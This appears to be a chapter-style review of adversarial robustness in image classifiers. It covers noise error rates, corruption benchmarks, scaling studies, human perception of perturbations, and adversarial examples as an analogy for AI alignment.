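For random noise there is a mathematical reason to expect that it does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a correctly classified image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can change the label, and that part has standard deviation σ however many values the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. An error rate of μ in noise therefore puts the nearest error at

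d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The whole noise vector is much longer, with an L2 length of about σ√n for n values. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, this is typically 5.54.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

A linear classifier that gets 99% of the noisy copies right still has an error 24 times closer to the original input than a typical noisy copy is. This happens because the input has many dimensions. With only three input values, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

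The boundaries of deep networks curve, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the photograph, and an attack aimed at the same label found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so an estimate based on one label can miss much closer errors.

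A theorem also covers curved boundaries, but it concerns distances from the noisy copies rather than from the clean image. For any classifier that mislabels a share μ < 1/2 of the copies, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the most robust possible for a given error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

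Conversely, a test with tiny perturbations can be informative about much larger random ones. If the boundary is flat and no error lies within the usual L2 budget of 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error at most about once in 3.5 million tries, even though that noise is eleven times as long as the budget.

Resistance to small adversarial perturbations doesn't always come with better accuracy in noise. The robust MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, because its behaviour is far from linear. Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that had only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in noise. Testing in noise is easy and could have revealed early that these defences were flawed.

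### Blur, fog and changes of style

Ford and colleagues tested models on a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and training on noisy images raised average accuracy. Adversarial training helped more with every kind of blur, while training on noisy images helped more with noise.

Both methods reduced accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. A plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the differences between pixels that make an object visible, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences.

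Robustness to noise can be narrow. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate at the most severe noise level when the researchers added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

There is less evidence about style. Networks trained with AdvProp did better on images with altered textures than ordinarily trained networks, but AdvProp uses small perturbations and doesn't aim for high robust accuracy, so this doesn't show that the most robust networks classify drawings or paintings better.

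### Thirty-six models under visible changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether larger models and training sets make classifiers more reliable under changes that people can see. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
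- a first set of geometric patterns laid over the picture
- a second, more varied set of such patterns
- manipulations with objects from another image collection
- the corruption benchmark, with its blur, noise and weather
- artistic renditions of the same classes

None of these changes was tailored to a particular model. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly classified images that it misclassifies after the change, averaged over the six kinds of change.

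This rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. These figures come from separate fits, but larger models usually have more training data (correlation 0.59). In a joint fit, the effect of model size was 12.5 points and the effect of data only 0.46. From 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the separate fit predicts an improvement of 13.5 points and the joint fit only 2.

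Comparisons within one family of models avoid some of this confounding. The four DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million carefully selected images, and the larger ones were more robust. The largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with more training data were almost always more robust, so the amount of data probably matters more than the joint fit suggests. Data quality matters too, since two large SigLIP models had about 155 times as much data as DINOv2 but did not quite match its best result.

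Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient attacks, so their results are not evidence of progress against small worst-case perturbations, which still defeat models such as CLIP.

They also compared five models with six people, who sorted pictures into ten classes with no time limit. A geometric pattern covered each picture at one of four strengths, and each person saw 25 pictures per strength. Average human accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength, while even the best models were only about 87% accurate at the highest. One of the two models that came closest to people was a ResNet-50 trained on such patterns. This kind of training also helped with patterns that had new shapes and angles, but not with new colours. The human comparison is small and covers only one of the six kinds of change.

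### Gradients that look like objects

Plotted as an image, an ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient tends to follow the edges and parts of the object. This fits the idea that adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on faint patterns, leaving it sensitive mainly to changes that people would also notice. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the internal features of robust networks seem closer to human intuition, and that much applied research relies on this although it still needed confirmation.

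The link is now strong enough to help rank models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compute one gradient per image, extract the edges of both the gradient and the image, and measure how well the two sets of edges match. Their ranking of 38 models, including some that answer questions about pictures, agreed with an attack-based ranking on 83.7% of pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%. Moving the gradient's values to random positions greatly reduced the agreement, so the agreement depends on where the network is sensitive, not just on how sensitive it is. Wang and colleagues have no general theory of why the match predicts robustness, and they compare models only within groups that face the same task and attack.

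Object-like gradients also let a classifier generate images. Following a robust network's gradient towards "bird" well beyond the usual budget gradually adds bird-like features to the picture. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people see such features too. They altered photographs using ResNet-50 networks trained with different L2 budgets, then showed each result to online participants for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories.

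When perturbations of length 30 were made using a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a real photograph of the target animal had similarly little effect. When the picture was made from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing.

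A perturbation with an L2 length of 30 is nearly five times as long as the largest possible under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. If spread evenly, it would change each value by about 20 brightness steps. Many of these pictures may have come to show another animal, as happened with some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that robust networks and people respond to similar features than it is that tiny changes fool people.

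### Do subtle perturbations affect people?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people when the task is made hard. They showed 38 people a picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps and came from an attack on ten networks at once. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. For comparison, they also tested the same perturbation turned upside down, which was equally strong but hardly affected the networks.

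People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference, in what appears to be the same group of 38. Part of the difference may be because the perturbation hides useful parts of the animal. People also made more mistakes with them when there was no time limit, at 13.5% against 8.9%.

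A second test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed people an object that matched neither of the two labels they could choose, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation that pushed networks towards one of those labels. People chose that label more often than chance, which damage to the picture alone would not explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, though the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. People chose the first version about 56% of the time, against 50% for indifference. Two similar experiments with 389 people each gave biases of about 4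 and 6 points, and larger perturbations had larger effects. People had no better basis for their choice, so the results show a slight sensitivity to the patterns that networks use, not that anyone mistook the photograph for a cat.

Studies with more conspicuous adversarial images disagree about how closely people's labels match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a network will give, even for images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement is weak and varies widely between people and images. Its experiments suggest that participants made educated guesses based on features such as colour and the few labels available, and agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for this. The mirrored and upside-down perturbations in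 the subtler experiments help rule out some of these shortcuts, because flipping a perturbation preserves its colours and textures.

### A small case of misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The set of images that a network confidently labels "cat" has a far higher dimension than the set of real pictures, so it includes vast numbers of images that no person would call a cat. Alignment poses a similar problem because an AI system has to behave well over an enormous range of possible inputs, and its developers can check only a few of them.

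The image problem is much easier to study. People agree on the right label for most photographs, the perturbation budget is explicit, and anyone can measure whether a new method improves robust accuracy. More than a decade of work has not solved the problem, and Salvatore and colleagues take this as a warning that alignment in general may be harder.

The analogy covers only part of what people mean by misalignment. Adversarial examples are rare unless someone searches for them, but a system with the wrong aims could do harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. A classifier can also mislabel a cat without having any aims, so fixing its perception would not show how to give a more capable system the right aims. There is often no agreed answer on values and intentions that could serve as the label.

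Even for images, human judgement is a clear standard only when the changes are small. In an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the same kind of perturbation that changed a robust network's answers also changed people's answers, but it had to be about twice as large. When a perturbation is large enough to change people's answers, a change in the network's label is no longer evidence that its concept differs from a human one.
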